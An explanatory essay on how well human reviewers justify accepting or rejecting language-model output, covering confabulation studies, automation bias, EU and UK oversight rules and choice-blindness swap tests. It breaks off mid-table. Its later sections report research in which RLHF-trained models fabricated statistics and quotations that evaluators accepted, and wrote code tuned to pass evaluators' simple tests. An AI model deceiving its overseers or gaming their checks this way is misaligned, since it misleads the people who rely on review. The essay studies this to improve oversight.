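# Can reviewers explain why they accepted or rejected a language model's output?

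## What it takes to explain a decision to accept or reject

Language models produce text and computer code, some of which is wrong, so many organisations have a person review the output before others rely on it. This *reviewer* accepts the output, rejects it, corrects it or ranks it against another. Reviewers often write down the reason for their decision in a *review note*. A manager, a regulator or the model's developer may later read the note as evidence that the reviewer checked the output, though some notes are better evidence than others.

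Suppose a letting agent asks a model to summarise a lease. According to the summary, the tenant must give 60 days' notice before moving out, but clause 14.2 of the lease requires only 30. A tenant who trusted the summary could pay a month's rent unnecessarily. Four reviewers receive the summary and the lease, and each leaves a different note.

Three questions help to sort reviewers' notes. Is the reason specific to this output, or would it fit another just as well? Is it true of the output and its source? Would the verdict change if the cited fact changed?

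| Review note | Specific | True | Decisive | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Clear and accurate, approved" | No | No | Cites no fact | Wrong |
| "Approved, the 60-day notice matches the lease" | Yes | No | Yes, on paper | Wrong |
| "Rejected, clause 14.2 says 30 days" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Right |
| "Rejected, something is off about the notice term" | Partly | Yes, but vague | Cites no fact | Right |

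Only the note that cites clause 14.2 gives a *grounded reason*, which meets all three criteria. "Clear and accurate" is a *bare assertion*, which restates the verdict as if it were a reason. It is also a *generic note*, since a reviewer could paste it under almost any lease summary.

The note about the matching 60 days is more troublesome because it looks like the result of a check. It includes the term, the figure and the source, and a supervisor can discover that it is false only by opening the lease, which means repeating the review. The reviewer may have found clause 14.2 and misread it, or she may never have opened the lease, in which case nothing in the clause could have changed her verdict. "Decisive" can therefore mean that the cited fact ought to settle the matter, or that it did settle the matter for this reviewer. Anyone with the note and the lease can judge the first, but the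 wording of the note doesn't show whether the second is true.

A reason can also be specific and true but too minor to decide whether the output should be accepted. Suppose a reviewer had written "Approved, the notice term has its own heading". The heading exists, but few people would have rejected the summary for lacking one, and the figure directly below it is wrong.

A reviewer who says only that something felt off may reach the right verdict but give almost no reason for it. She may have guessed, or she may have read several hundred leases and noticed an odd figure before she could say what was odd about it, since skilled judgement is not always easy to put into words. Either way, the next person has to look for the fault, and an organisation that scores its reviewers only on right verdicts will learn nothing about the quality of their reasons.

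### Plausible reasons and faithful reasons

Interpretability researchers, who try to explain why AI models produce their outputs, have met the same gap between convincing and correct explanations. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate two properties that earlier work had often conflated. An explanation is *plausible* to the extent that it convinces people and *faithful* to the extent that it accurately reflects the reasoning behind the model's decision, and it can have either property without the other. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge relies on reasoning the model didn't use, which Jacovi and Goldberg suggest may be the worst case.

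Jacovi and Goldberg also imagine a program that explains a model by highlighting words in its input. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. People who used this program would make better decisions, because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, but the highlights would have no connection with how the model worked. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human ratings of an explanation measure only its plausibility, and that researchers should not use them to test faithfulness. One alternative they describe is *erasure*, in which researchers delete the parts of the input that the explanation marks as most important and check whether the model's decision changes.

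Both terms apply to people with little adjustment. A *plausible reason* is one that convinces a reader, whether or not it drove the decision, and a *faithful reason* is one that actually drove it. Suppose a reviewer approved the lease summary because the last twenty had been fine, but wrote that the 60-day notice matched the lease. Her reason was plausible but unfaithful. "Approved, this tool is usually right" would have been faithful, and readers would have known that she had checked nothing. A reason can also be grounded but unfaithful. A reviewer may dislike the tone of a summary, decide to reject it, then look for a fault and come across clause 14.2. Her note is specific, true and enough to justify the rejection, but the fault it cites is not why she rejected the summary.

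Erasure is essentially the test of decisiveness applied to a machine, and it works only partly on people. An experimenter can change clause 14.2 to 60 days and rerun the model from the same starting point, but a human reviewer remembers the earlier version. Organisations can still compare a reviewer's decisions across many similar outputs, or plant known mistakes (*seeded errors*) in some of them, as researchers did with doctors who checked AI-drafted replies to patients. These methods show whether a reviewer's verdicts respond to errors, but they give only indirect evidence of the reason for any one verdict.

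People also explain themselves for purposes other than accuracy. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) lists teaching, assigning blame, and justification or persuasion, among others, and treats plausibility as an incentive of the person explaining. A reviewer whose manager reads her notes has that incentive. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation to lose some information, and they ask for degrees of faithfulness instead of a yes or no. Measuring those degrees remains an open problem even for models, according to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), because researchers use indirect measures whose conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

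### How a sincere reason can miss the cause

A reviewer may write an unfaithful note without meaning to mislead. Nisbett and Wilson give the classic evidence in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). Posing as consumer researchers in a shop, they asked 52 passersby to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings and explain the choice. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the right-most to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked directly whether it had mattered, virtually everyone said no.

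Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people who explain a choice often report what seems a likely cause of such a choice, without consulting any memory of how they made it. For example, someone who chose a pair of stockings because it was on the right may cite its quality, which seems a more acceptable reason. Such explanations are sometimes correct, because the likely cause is sometimes the real one. When it is not, the result is *confabulation*, a sincere but false explanation made up afterwards. Later work on choice blindness, in which experimenters secretly swap the option a person chose, has extended this argument.

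Another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments comes closer to the reviewer's situation. Students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him behave warmly and half saw him behave coldly and rigidly, but his looks, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both versions. Most of those who saw the warm teacher found these features attractive, while a majority of those who saw the cold one found them irritating. The students who disliked him insisted that his accent and mannerisms had lowered their opinion of him, when in fact their dislike of him had made those features seem irritating. Nisbett and Wilson didn't study anything like reviewing, but a reviewer who likes the prose of a summary could make a similar mistake. They might rate the content as accurate because they liked the summary overall, then say they liked it because it was accurate.

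They acknowledged the limits of their studies. Some shoppers may have known that position influenced them and denied it to avoid looking foolish. In other experiments, the factor under study may have been only one of several causes, so a person who named a different cause could have been right. The studies also could not show that people are never accurate about their own thinking.

Later critics disputed the interpretation. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, take up Smith and Miller's 1978 argument that position was at most a distant cause of the choice. Shoppers tended to examine the stockings one pair at a time, from left to right. If a shopper followed the rule "if this pair is no worse than the last, prefer it", she would end up choosing the right-most of the identical pairs. She would still have been comparing quality, and would be correct to say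 so. Newell and Shanks argue that calling her unconsciously influenced by position is like saying that someone who viewed apartments from Monday to Thursday and took the last one was unconsciously influenced by the day of the week. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article on the same experiment, likewise argues that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself.

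The objection is a good one, although Newell and Shanks inferred the shoppers' rule and nobody asked the shoppers about it. If the critics are right, the shoppers accurately reported their reason when they said "better quality", but the reason was false because the stockings were the same. This is a problem for anyone who reads review notes, because a reviewer may also report her own thinking accurately and still be wrong about the lease.

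More recent evidence suggests that people often do know why they chose. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had participants make 100 choices between pairs of homes or films that differed on nine attributes, such as size or quality of plot. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained the actual choices. Average correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across the studies (1 would mean perfect agreement). Observers who saw all of a participant's choices and were paid for accuracy estimated the weights less accurately than the participant did. This makes it unlikely that people merely guess at their own reasons as an outsider would.

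Individual accuracy, however, ran from near perfect to worse than chance, and no questionnaire about self-insight predicted who would be accurate. The task also made introspection easier, because participants were given the attributes and told to pay attention to how they were choosing. A reviewer with a page of prose has to work out for herself what deserves attention. These results suggest that a reviewer's account of her own decision carries some information, but that its reliability varies a good deal from person to person and her confidence in it is a poor guide to its accuracy. Newell and Shanks recommend asking people about their reasons during the decision or as soon as possible afterwards, which counts against notes that reviewers fill in at the end of a shift.

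### Following the machine

Some reviewers' notes hide the fact that the output's content hardly affected the decision. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion and overlook evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms, both familiar from older automated systems: people act on wrong advice, and they miss problems that the system fails to flag. A reviewer who accepts the 60 days with the lease open in front of her is acting on wrong advice. If the summary left out a penalty clause and she did not notice, she would be missing a problem that the system failed to flag. *Deference* means accepting an output because of its source, confidence or fluency, without checking its content. It can save time when little is at stake, but fluency is a bad reason for it. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of accountability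 for language models, points out that the way a model delivers a statement does not reliably show whether evidence supports it.

Expertise only partly protects reviewers from accepting wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The experimenters had simulated the product and made 12 of its last 40 suggestions wrong, so the figures do not apply directly to a clinic. Ease of checking also seems to matter. Research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found that explanations reduce over-reliance when verifying the machine's answer is easier than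 doing the task alone. A contract summary that cited clause 14.2 beside the notice period would come close to meeting that condition.

### Why organisations collect review notes

One purpose is to improve the model. Developers commonly show people two answers to the same request, ask which is better and train on the results. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, describes the usual procedure, which fits a *reward model*, a program that gives each answer a score, to these choices. It rests on the Bradley–Terry formula:

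P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability rises towards 1 as A's lead grows. The formula does not include the reviewer's reason. If a reviewer picks a lease summary that has the right notice period and also a friendlier tone, the choice alone does not show which difference mattered. A note from the reviewer can show this if it is reasonably faithful, but a developer who acts on an unfaithful note may fix the wrong thing.

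Correcting the output in hand requires only a grounded reason. Whoever repairs the summary needs to know that clause 14.2 requires 30 days, but not whether that clause or an irritating tone first prompted the reviewer to reject it.

The remaining purpose of an explanation is to prove that somebody checked, and much of the pressure to do this comes from the law. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026) defines human oversight of automated decisions as active involvement, in which people assess the system's outputs and override or disregard them where necessary. The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing such a system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to remain aware of automation bias. For certain biometric identifications, at least two competent people must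 separately verify the match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. The rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament Research's *AI Act* timeline. Article 14 does not itself require a written reason, but an organisation that wants to show afterwards that its overseers used their powers needs some record. The law firm DLA Piper, commenting on the EDPS checklist, says the hard part is building a process that staff can carry out and document.

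In Britain, the law may treat decisions as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its outputs, according to Data Protection Report's account of the UK regulator's proposed framework for auditing AI. The regulator's own guidance, the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, contrasts two candidates for the same job. A hiring manager weighs up one candidate's score, profile and responses, while the other candidate is rejected because a manager clicked on a low automated score. A log of clicks would show a human decision in both cases. A note that cites a particular answer from the application would be better evidence of an assessment, because a manager can hardly write it without having looked at the application or at someone else's notes on it. A generic note such as "Score and profile reviewed, not suitable" is weaker evidence,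 because a manager can write it without looking at either.

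## Annotators whose chosen answer was secretly swapped

A reviewer who cites a particular detail in her note has looked at it, but she may have done so only after deciding, when the form asked for a reason. An experimenter can test for this by secretly replacing the text she chose with another before she explains her choice. If she gives a reason that fits only the replacement, that reason cannot have led to her choice. This procedure is called a *swap test*, and psychologists call the failure to notice the mismatch *choice blindness*.

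In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu secretly swapped annotators' chosen answers to test whether they would stand by their original choices or defend whichever answer was shown as theirs. The test used *preference annotation*, in which annotators compare pairs of answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a reward model to these comparisons, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This method assumes that a choice expresses a stable preference.

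### How Wu's experiment worked

Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants had to be fluent in English and have an approval rate of at least 95% for earlier work. The conversations came from Anthropic's public dataset of conversations with an AI assistant, each of which has two possible replies. Wu picked 300 pairs of short replies and showed each participant 20 random pairs.

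On each of the 20 trials, the participant read the conversation so far, compared two replies side by side and selected the better one. On ten trials, a new page then showed a single reply, told the participant that they had selected it as the better one and asked them to justify the choice in writing. This was the reply they had chosen on six of those trials and the one they had rejected on the other four. The page did not label the reply "A" or "B" or show the other reply, so participants had to rely on memory. They could not copy and paste, and the software checked that each justification was in English, long enough and reasonably varied in vocabulary.

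The swap took place after the participant had chosen an answer. The 91% figure below therefore applies to the explanations and does not mean that 91% of the recorded preferences were wrong.

### What the justifications referred to

Each of the 50 participants had four answers swapped, for a total of 200 swapped trials. Participants pointed out the swap in 18 trials and did not point it out in the other 182, or 91%. Wu gives a 95% confidence interval of 86.2% to 94.2%, which treats all 200 trials as independent. But each person supplied four of them, and someone who catches one swap will probably watch for the next, so the real uncertainty is likely to be somewhat greater.

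A justification counted as a detection only if it explicitly said that the reply shown was not the one the participant had selected. Complaints about the reply's quality did not count. Wu initially coded all other justifications as confabulated. A further round of coding classified each justification by the reply it was about, and its results are more informative.

| Category | Example | Number | Share of the 182 unreported swaps |
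|---|---|---|---|
| Detected: objects that the reply is the wrong one | "This is not the answer I selected" | 18 | n/a |
| Recall: matches the reply originally chosen | "It went into further details on what Columbus wanted to do" | 69 | 37.9% |
| Accepted: matches the reply swapped in | "It provides a clear list of steps" | 42 | 23.1% |
| Generic: could match either reply | "Good response. I like it" | 71 | 39.0% |

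The participant who praised a clear list of steps was looking at a reply that contained one, but the reply they had actually chosen did not. Their reason was specific, true of the text on the screen and a sensible ground for preferring it, but it could not have led them to their original choice. The reason was therefore grounded but not faithful. The 42 justifications of this kind are the study's clearest evidence of confabulation, and they came from less than a quarter of the swaps that participants did not report.

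The comment about Columbus is the reverse case. The participant praised details that were missing from the reply on the screen but present in the reply they had chosen. A supervisor who compared the comment with the screen would have called it false. But the participant must have remembered the details from the earlier page, so the comment is better evidence of reading than the accurate remark about the list. Recall was also more common than acceptance. Of the 111 unreported justifications specific enough to trace, 69 (62%) matched the original choice, even though participants had a different text in front of them when they wrote them.

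These 69 suggest that some reasons draw on memory of a real comparison, but they do not show that the remembered detail determined the choice. A participant could have preferred a reply for its friendly tone, then cited the passage about Columbus because they remembered it and it sounded like a better reason, much as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers cited quality.

Generic justifications formed the largest group, and they don't show whether a participant was remembering a reason or inventing one. Someone who compared the replies carefully but disliked typing might write "Good response. I like it", as might someone who clicked at random. These notes passed the checks on length and vocabulary, so an organisation can't rely on a minimum word count to get reasons from its reviewers.

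### Why an ordinary note cannot be sorted this way

Wu could trace the justifications because the text annotators were shown differed from the text they had chosen. In ordinary reviewing, the two are the same. If a reviewer chooses a reply with a list of steps and the reply stays on her screen, she could write "it provides a clear list of steps" whether she is drawing on her earlier comparison or on a glance at the reply while she fills in the box.

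The same difficulty arose in the experiment that introduced choice blindness. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. For three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a hidden card to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% including those they identified afterwards. Some explanations mentioned features that only the substituted face had. Others could only be about the original choice, such as praise for a smile when the woman in the substituted photograph looked solemn. These two groups are early versions of Wu's accepted and recall categories. Johansson and colleagues acknowledged that they could not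 make the same distinction for explanations of choices they had not swapped.

Johansson and colleagues found few differences between the explanations people gave after a swap and those they gave otherwise. Independent raters who did not know which trials involved a swap found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty. Explanations averaged 38 characters after a swap and 33 otherwise, a difference that was not significant. Participants were no more likely to laugh or to be lost for a reason after a swap. They questioned their own motives more often, but only in 5% of explanations. In Wu's experiment, too, neither length nor timing distinguished justifications for undetected swaps from genuine ones. Managers are therefore unlikely to identify invented reasons by counting words or timing how long annotators take to fill in the form.

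Johansson and colleagues suggested that people may usually confabulate the reasons for their choices, even when nobody has tampered with those choices. Wu's recall category counts against the strongest version of that idea, because over a third of the justifications for unreported swaps referred to the original text, even though describing the text on the page would have been easier.

### Noticing a swap and saying nothing

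The 91% counts the swaps that participants did not mention, but they may have noticed some of these. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, looked for signs of this by measuring pupils, which widen with surprise. They asked 64 people to choose between pictures and swapped the chosen picture on eight of 30 trials. Pupils were wider after swaps than after untouched choices, whether or not the participant objected. The researchers then explained the trick and asked participants to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet. Participants correctly picked 135 of the 206 swaps they had not reported (65.5%), which Grassi and colleagues count as *covert detection*.

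That percentage is rough because people who know that swaps took place can partly work out afterwards which pairs were swapped, and because the result depended heavily on the pictures. Participants identified 115 of 138 unreported swaps with colour photographs but only 20 of 68 with black-and-white faces, and more than a third of all their picks in the faces experiment were wrong. An earlier team had seen the same pupil widening and attributed it to mental effort without awareness. But the participants' own accounts support Grassi and colleagues. Before anyone explained the trick, 30 of the 41 people in the photograph experiment said they had noticed the changes.

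During that experiment, ten people never objected to a swap. Nine of them later said they had assumed the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had just given reasons for the picture in front of them. Other participants thought they had pressed the wrong key. Knowingly making up a reason is not confabulation, but it still makes review notes unreliable. Participants who knew the picture was not their choice explained it anyway because the task called for an explanation, and they might have done the same with a review form.

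Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues found in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* that people also report swaps more often when they trust the system less. Partway through a computer version of the faces task, they staged a Windows error and sent in an actor to fix it. Some participants watched him fix it confidently, and others watched him struggle. On the next swap, 44% of those who had seen him struggle reported it, against 11% of those who had seen him succeed. By the swap after that, the difference was no longer statistically significant. In an online version with 442 Prolific workers, a welcome message that made the researchers seem inexperienced also raised reporting, but again only on the first swap. Participants seem to have assumed that the equipment was right and that the mistake was theirs. A reviewer who trusts her firm's software could easily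 do the same, deferring to its record of what she herself decided.

Wu's figure of 91% for unreported swaps also depends on what counts as noticing. Grassi and colleagues counted an explanation that clearly referred to the original picture as a report of the swap, even if the participant did not object. If all 69 of Wu's recall justifications were counted the same way, the unreported share would fall to 56.5%. That would probably count too many swaps as noticed, because a justification can match the original reply without clearly referring to it, and a participant may have written from memory without reading the new page. The true rate of unnoticed swaps could be well below 91%, but we can't tell from the written justifications how far below.

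Direct questions reveal more. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) asked people in Argentina how far they agreed with 12 political statements. They then showed participants four of their answers, two of which the software had moved to the opposite side of the scale, and asked whether they would like to change any. Participants left 55% of the altered answers as they were, but reported less confidence in these than in their genuine answers. Asking reviewers to rate their confidence might therefore reveal doubts that their written reasons leave out, although the Argentine result is an average over thousands of answers and would be little help in judging a single note.

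Some participants may also have changed their minds. Grassi and colleagues recorded people saying the pictures were so alike that they had just picked one. Wu's pairs could be close too, since the selection rule required only a modest difference in wording. Researchers and annotators also agree on the better reply in only about 63% of cases in this dataset. A participant who had barely preferred one reply might reread the other and come to prefer it for its list of steps. "It provides a clear list of steps" would then honestly explain their new preference, but not their earlier click. A developer would still have a problem, because a preference that reverses within seconds is a weak basis for training.

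### How far the result carries over to reviewers

Wu's page made the swap hard to catch because it showed one reply with nothing to compare it against. Professional annotation tools often keep both replies in view, and ordinary preference annotation doesn't ask for a written reason. Wu points out that having to write a reason might have made participants more attentive, or might have pushed them to write something regardless of what they thought. The setup most resembles workplaces where reviewers decide on one screen and explain on another, or write up their reasons at the end of the day.

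Fifty participants are enough to show that unreported swaps are common in this setting, but too few to show who is prone to them. Crowd workers may also care less about a stranger's chatbot conversation than a letting agent cares about a lease she must defend to a tenant. The evidence on whether higher stakes help is mixed. Grassi and colleagues offered some participants a better chance in a prize draw for correct answers and found no effect on reporting, but they cite an earlier study in which children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate caught about 85% of swaps.

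Wu used language models as coders, which matters more for some figures than for others. Two models agreed perfectly on which justifications reported a swap, which is believable because they only had to find an explicit objection. Deciding which of two replies a vague sentence refers to takes more judgement. Four models did the initial sorting, and a manual check changed three of their decisions. Three more models then audited the accepted category and reclassified 13 justifications, leaving 42, so the split between recall, accepted and generic is best read as approximate. Johansson and colleagues were stricter in their own content analysis, using human raters and keeping only the classifications on which all three agreed.

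Wu also deliberately flipped labels in the training data. Between a sixth and a third of them had to be wrong before the reward signal halved, while the standard accuracy measure barely changed. These experiments show how bad labels would affect a reward model, but not how many bad labels annotators produce.

### Running a swap test in an organisation

Suppose a letting agency asks its reviewers to choose between two model-written summaries of the same lease. The software would store each choice, but on a few occasions it would show the reviewer the summary she rejected and ask why she chose it. The agency could build pairs that differ on a point worth mentioning, such as a notice period of 30 days versus 60. If the summaries differ only in style, most explanations will be generic and nobody will be able to tell which summary they describe. Closed cases are safest because no altered record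 can reach a tenant.

Every item should offer a way to object, whether or not it contains a swap. Marchant and colleagues included a button for "I chose the other card" among the possible reasons, and in their first experiment people pressed it on fewer than 5% of the trials without a swap. Such a button would show the agency how often its reviewers raise false alarms as well as how often they catch a swap. The wording needs care, since seeing the button may make reviewers suspect that something is wrong. For their online experiment, Marchant and colleagues changed it to "I actually prefer the other face". Swaps should also be rare, because people who catch one become suspicious. For that reason, Johansson and colleagues also calculated their results without the trials that followed a participant's first detection.

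The people who sort the notes should see both summaries but not know which one the reviewer chose or which one the software displayed. They need only say whether a note fits the first summary, the second or both, and the agency can match their answers to the stored choices. A short interview afterwards would help find reviewers who noticed a swap and kept quiet. The interviewer could first ask whether anything seemed odd, then explain the swaps, ask the reviewer to pick them out and count her wrong picks.

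A small team can get only a rough estimate of how often its reviewers catch swaps. Twenty reviewers with three swaps each give 60 trials. If they caught six, the 95% interval would run from about 5% to 20%, and accounting for repeated trials by the same person would widen it. Three swaps are too few to judge an individual, so the results should not be used in appraisals. Managers also should not rely on reviewers' belief that they would spot a swap. Among participants in the 2005 experiment who had noticed nothing, 84% believed they would have noticed such a change.

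A swap test deceives the people who take it, so consent needs careful thought. Grassi and colleagues asked for consent before the experiment and again after explaining its purpose. Wu gave participants a written explanation at the end and let them withdraw their data without losing their pay. Employees are in a weaker position than volunteers because refusing a manager is harder than leaving an online study. An employer could announce in advance that some records will be altered during a given period, let staff opt out without giving a reason, and have someone outside their line of management hold the results. Afterwards, it should tell each reviewer which items it changed and offer to delete their data. The announcement will make reviewers more watchful, so the test will probably understate how many swaps would normally go unnoticed.

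The agency could use the same test to compare ways of asking for a reason. Marchant and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which participants detected 33% of swaps under the usual procedure and 80% when an interviewer guided them through describing how they had chosen. A form with the question "What did you compare, and where did the two summaries differ?" might provide some of the same benefit and cost much less than an interview. The agency could give that form to half its reviewers and a plain "Reason for choice" box to the other half, then count how many notes in each group match the summary the reviewer actually chose.

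## Evaluators persuaded by fluent wrong answers

A swap test can expose a reviewer who made up her reason after choosing, but not one who approved a summary because she found its supporting quotations convincing. The second reviewer's reason is faithful, since the quotations did persuade her, but the model wrote both the quotations and the claim they support. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, collected comments from people who had accepted wrong answers this way.

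The researchers were studying a possible side effect of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers want correct outputs, but the ratings they collect usually come from people with little time. If these raters approve wrong answers that sound well supported, the reward model will learn to score such answers highly. Training may then make the language model more convincing without making it more accurate.

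### The tasks and the results

For the reading task, evaluators saw a passage, a question about it, two possible answers, and a model's argument for the answer it had chosen. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which would take most people more than ten minutes to read, so evaluators had to skim or search. Wen and colleagues hired 35 people for this task through the freelance site Upwork. All were native English speakers, and most were teachers, writers, editors or students. They earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for an incorrect one.

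For the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge whether a program solved a problem. They could write their own test cases and run the program on them. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the benchmark's tests for that problem, an average of 34.

Evaluators in both tasks rated their confidence that the output was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Wen and colleagues treated any rating above 50% as acceptance. They did not tell evaluators whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. The *false acceptance rate* is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted.

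| Task | What the training rewarded | False acceptance before RLHF | False acceptance after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Arguments like those that earlier evaluators had believed | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Answers like those that chatbot users had preferred | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. An evaluator guessing at random would accept about half of the wrong answers. Evaluators of reading questions did only slightly better than that before the training and clearly worse after it. They also became more likely to accept a wrong answer with 100% confidence.

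### What the evaluators wrote

The reading task had a box labelled "Your reason" for evaluators to explain their judgments. One question asked what would follow from redirecting funds to open-access journals, which are free to read. The model wrongly answered that publishers would have more money, and supported this with passages formatted as quotations and full of figures about the benefit to national economies. According to Wen and colleagues, the model had fabricated these statistics. The evaluator wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

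The comment looks specific but is close to a bare assertion. It mentions two kinds of evidence that are both in the output, but it doesn't identify a single figure, so it would fit almost any argument with numbers in it. Someone who read the comment without the output might assume that the evaluator had found statistics in the passage, but all the evidence it mentions came from the model. The evaluator could have checked the output by looking for one of the figures in the passage, which was on the same screen. The figures also had little bearing on the question, because growth in a country's economy does not show that its publishers have more money.

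Other comments are more definite. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer because the evidence "directly states that Park's disguise was so good", but the model had invented that evidence too. Like the lease reviewer who noted that the 60-day notice "matches the lease", this evaluator cited a particular fact and wrongly implied that it came from the source.

Wen and colleagues also published comments on the same questions from evaluators who saw the model's output before RLHF. On one story, the model wrongly answered both before and after RLHF that beings called Belphins were an alien race and not robots. An evaluator who saw the pre-RLHF argument objected that the quoted text "does not support that the Belphins are not robots". An evaluator who saw the post-RLHF argument wrote that it "provides the evidence needed and thus the answer is correct". The first evaluator identified a gap between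 the quotation and the conclusion, but the second evaluator's comment could apply to any argument that contains quotations.

Evaluators can find a good reason to reject an argument without checking it against the source. One evaluator rejected an argument because it began by defending answer A and ended by defending answer B, which anyone could have noticed without reading the passage. Wen and colleagues observed that arguments contradicted themselves less after RLHF, so an evaluator who relied on spotting contradictions would have less to object to. A manager who sees a reviewer reject several clumsy summaries for good reasons therefore can't assume that she will catch a polished one that is wrong.

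These comments illustrate how people went wrong, but Wen and colleagues did not count how often each kind appeared. The comments also came from a screened group. The researchers first hired 45 people for the reading task and 20 for the programming task, and had each person judge ten trial outputs. After reading the verdicts and written reasons, they dismissed people with very low accuracy, especially those who blindly agreed with the model. They also dismissed programmers who submitted reasons that seemed to come from ChatGPT or wrote tests in the wrong format. Written reasons can therefore help identify the most careless reviewers, but the people who remained still accepted most of the RLHF-trained model's wrong answers in the reading task.

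### More time and more tests

Evaluators made more mistakes after RLHF, but records of their work suggest that they had not stopped trying. Their error rate on programs rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, even though they spent an average of 558 seconds after RLHF, compared with 540 before, and wrote slightly more tests with more varied inputs. On reading questions, they used the full three minutes both before and after. The extra 18 seconds on programs are too few to show that they worked much harder, but haste is an unlikely explanation for the added errors.

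In one case, a program passed all four tests that an evaluator wrote, and the evaluator was 100% confident that it was correct. But it passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. A note such as "Ran four tests, all passed" would have been specific and true and, unlike the comment about statistics, based on something the evaluator did beyond reading the output. However, the tests were too easy to show whether the program was correct. In a pilot study, evaluators had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and Wen and colleagues designed the training reward to imitate those tests. The model was therefore trained to pass almost exactly the kind of check that evaluators would later make.

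The programs also became harder to read after RLHF. Incorrect ones had fewer helper functions (small named pieces of code that each do one job) and more tangled logic. They had fewer of the obvious faults that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Evaluators who could not follow the code had to rely on their tests. A log of time spent and tests run would have made their work look diligent. A list of the inputs they tested would have been more useful, because another programmer could have seen that nobody had tried a very large number or an empty list.

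### Faults in the training set-up

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) later re-examined the original study's code and reported serious faults. In the reading task, the reward model never received the passage, so it could not check whether an argument was true and could reward only how it sounded. The language model received only the beginning of each passage during training. The paper estimates that 86–88% of these shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question, so the model could do little except guess and make the guess sound good.

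Chandna and colleagues reran the version of the reading task that used chatbot users' preferences. With the original set-up, the reward rose but accuracy did not, as Wen and colleagues had found. They then supplied the full passages, switched to a newer language model that could handle the length, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. The missing text therefore can't fully explain the original result.

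Wen's team told Chandna and colleagues that the limited information was intentional, because human evaluators often have limited information too. Chandna and colleagues reply that the paper does not mention this, and that developers would normally treat such gaps as bugs. The criticism seriously weakens the claim that standard training makes models misleading, at least on the reading task. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute the general risk, and point out that training on user feedback has already led some commercial systems to mislead people.

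The human results are less affected by these faults. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and the faults they found affected what the models received during training, not what the evaluators read. The evaluators had the passage, and many still accepted arguments it did not support. Their comments are therefore still good evidence of how people respond to a convincing falsehood, however the model came to write it. The size of the increase is much less informative because it depends on two small, old models and an unusual training process.

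The programming results are harder to interpret. Training cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model without these limits, so their effect is unknown.

### Persuasive arguments without the faulty training

Later experiments avoid this dispute by using existing models. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write an argument for and an argument against each answer to 100 commonsense questions, which each had one right answer and one wrong one. One question asked where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The right answer was a bedroom, and the argument against it was that people in many households share bedrooms. Such arguments only bring to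 mind circumstances that would make an answer more or less likely, without adding evidence about the specific case.

People recruited online rated how plausible each answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Palta and colleagues collected 3,000 ratings and compared them with earlier ratings of the same answers shown without arguments. The questions came from two datasets, so each table cell has two figures.

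| Argument shown | Change for wrong answers | Change for right answers |
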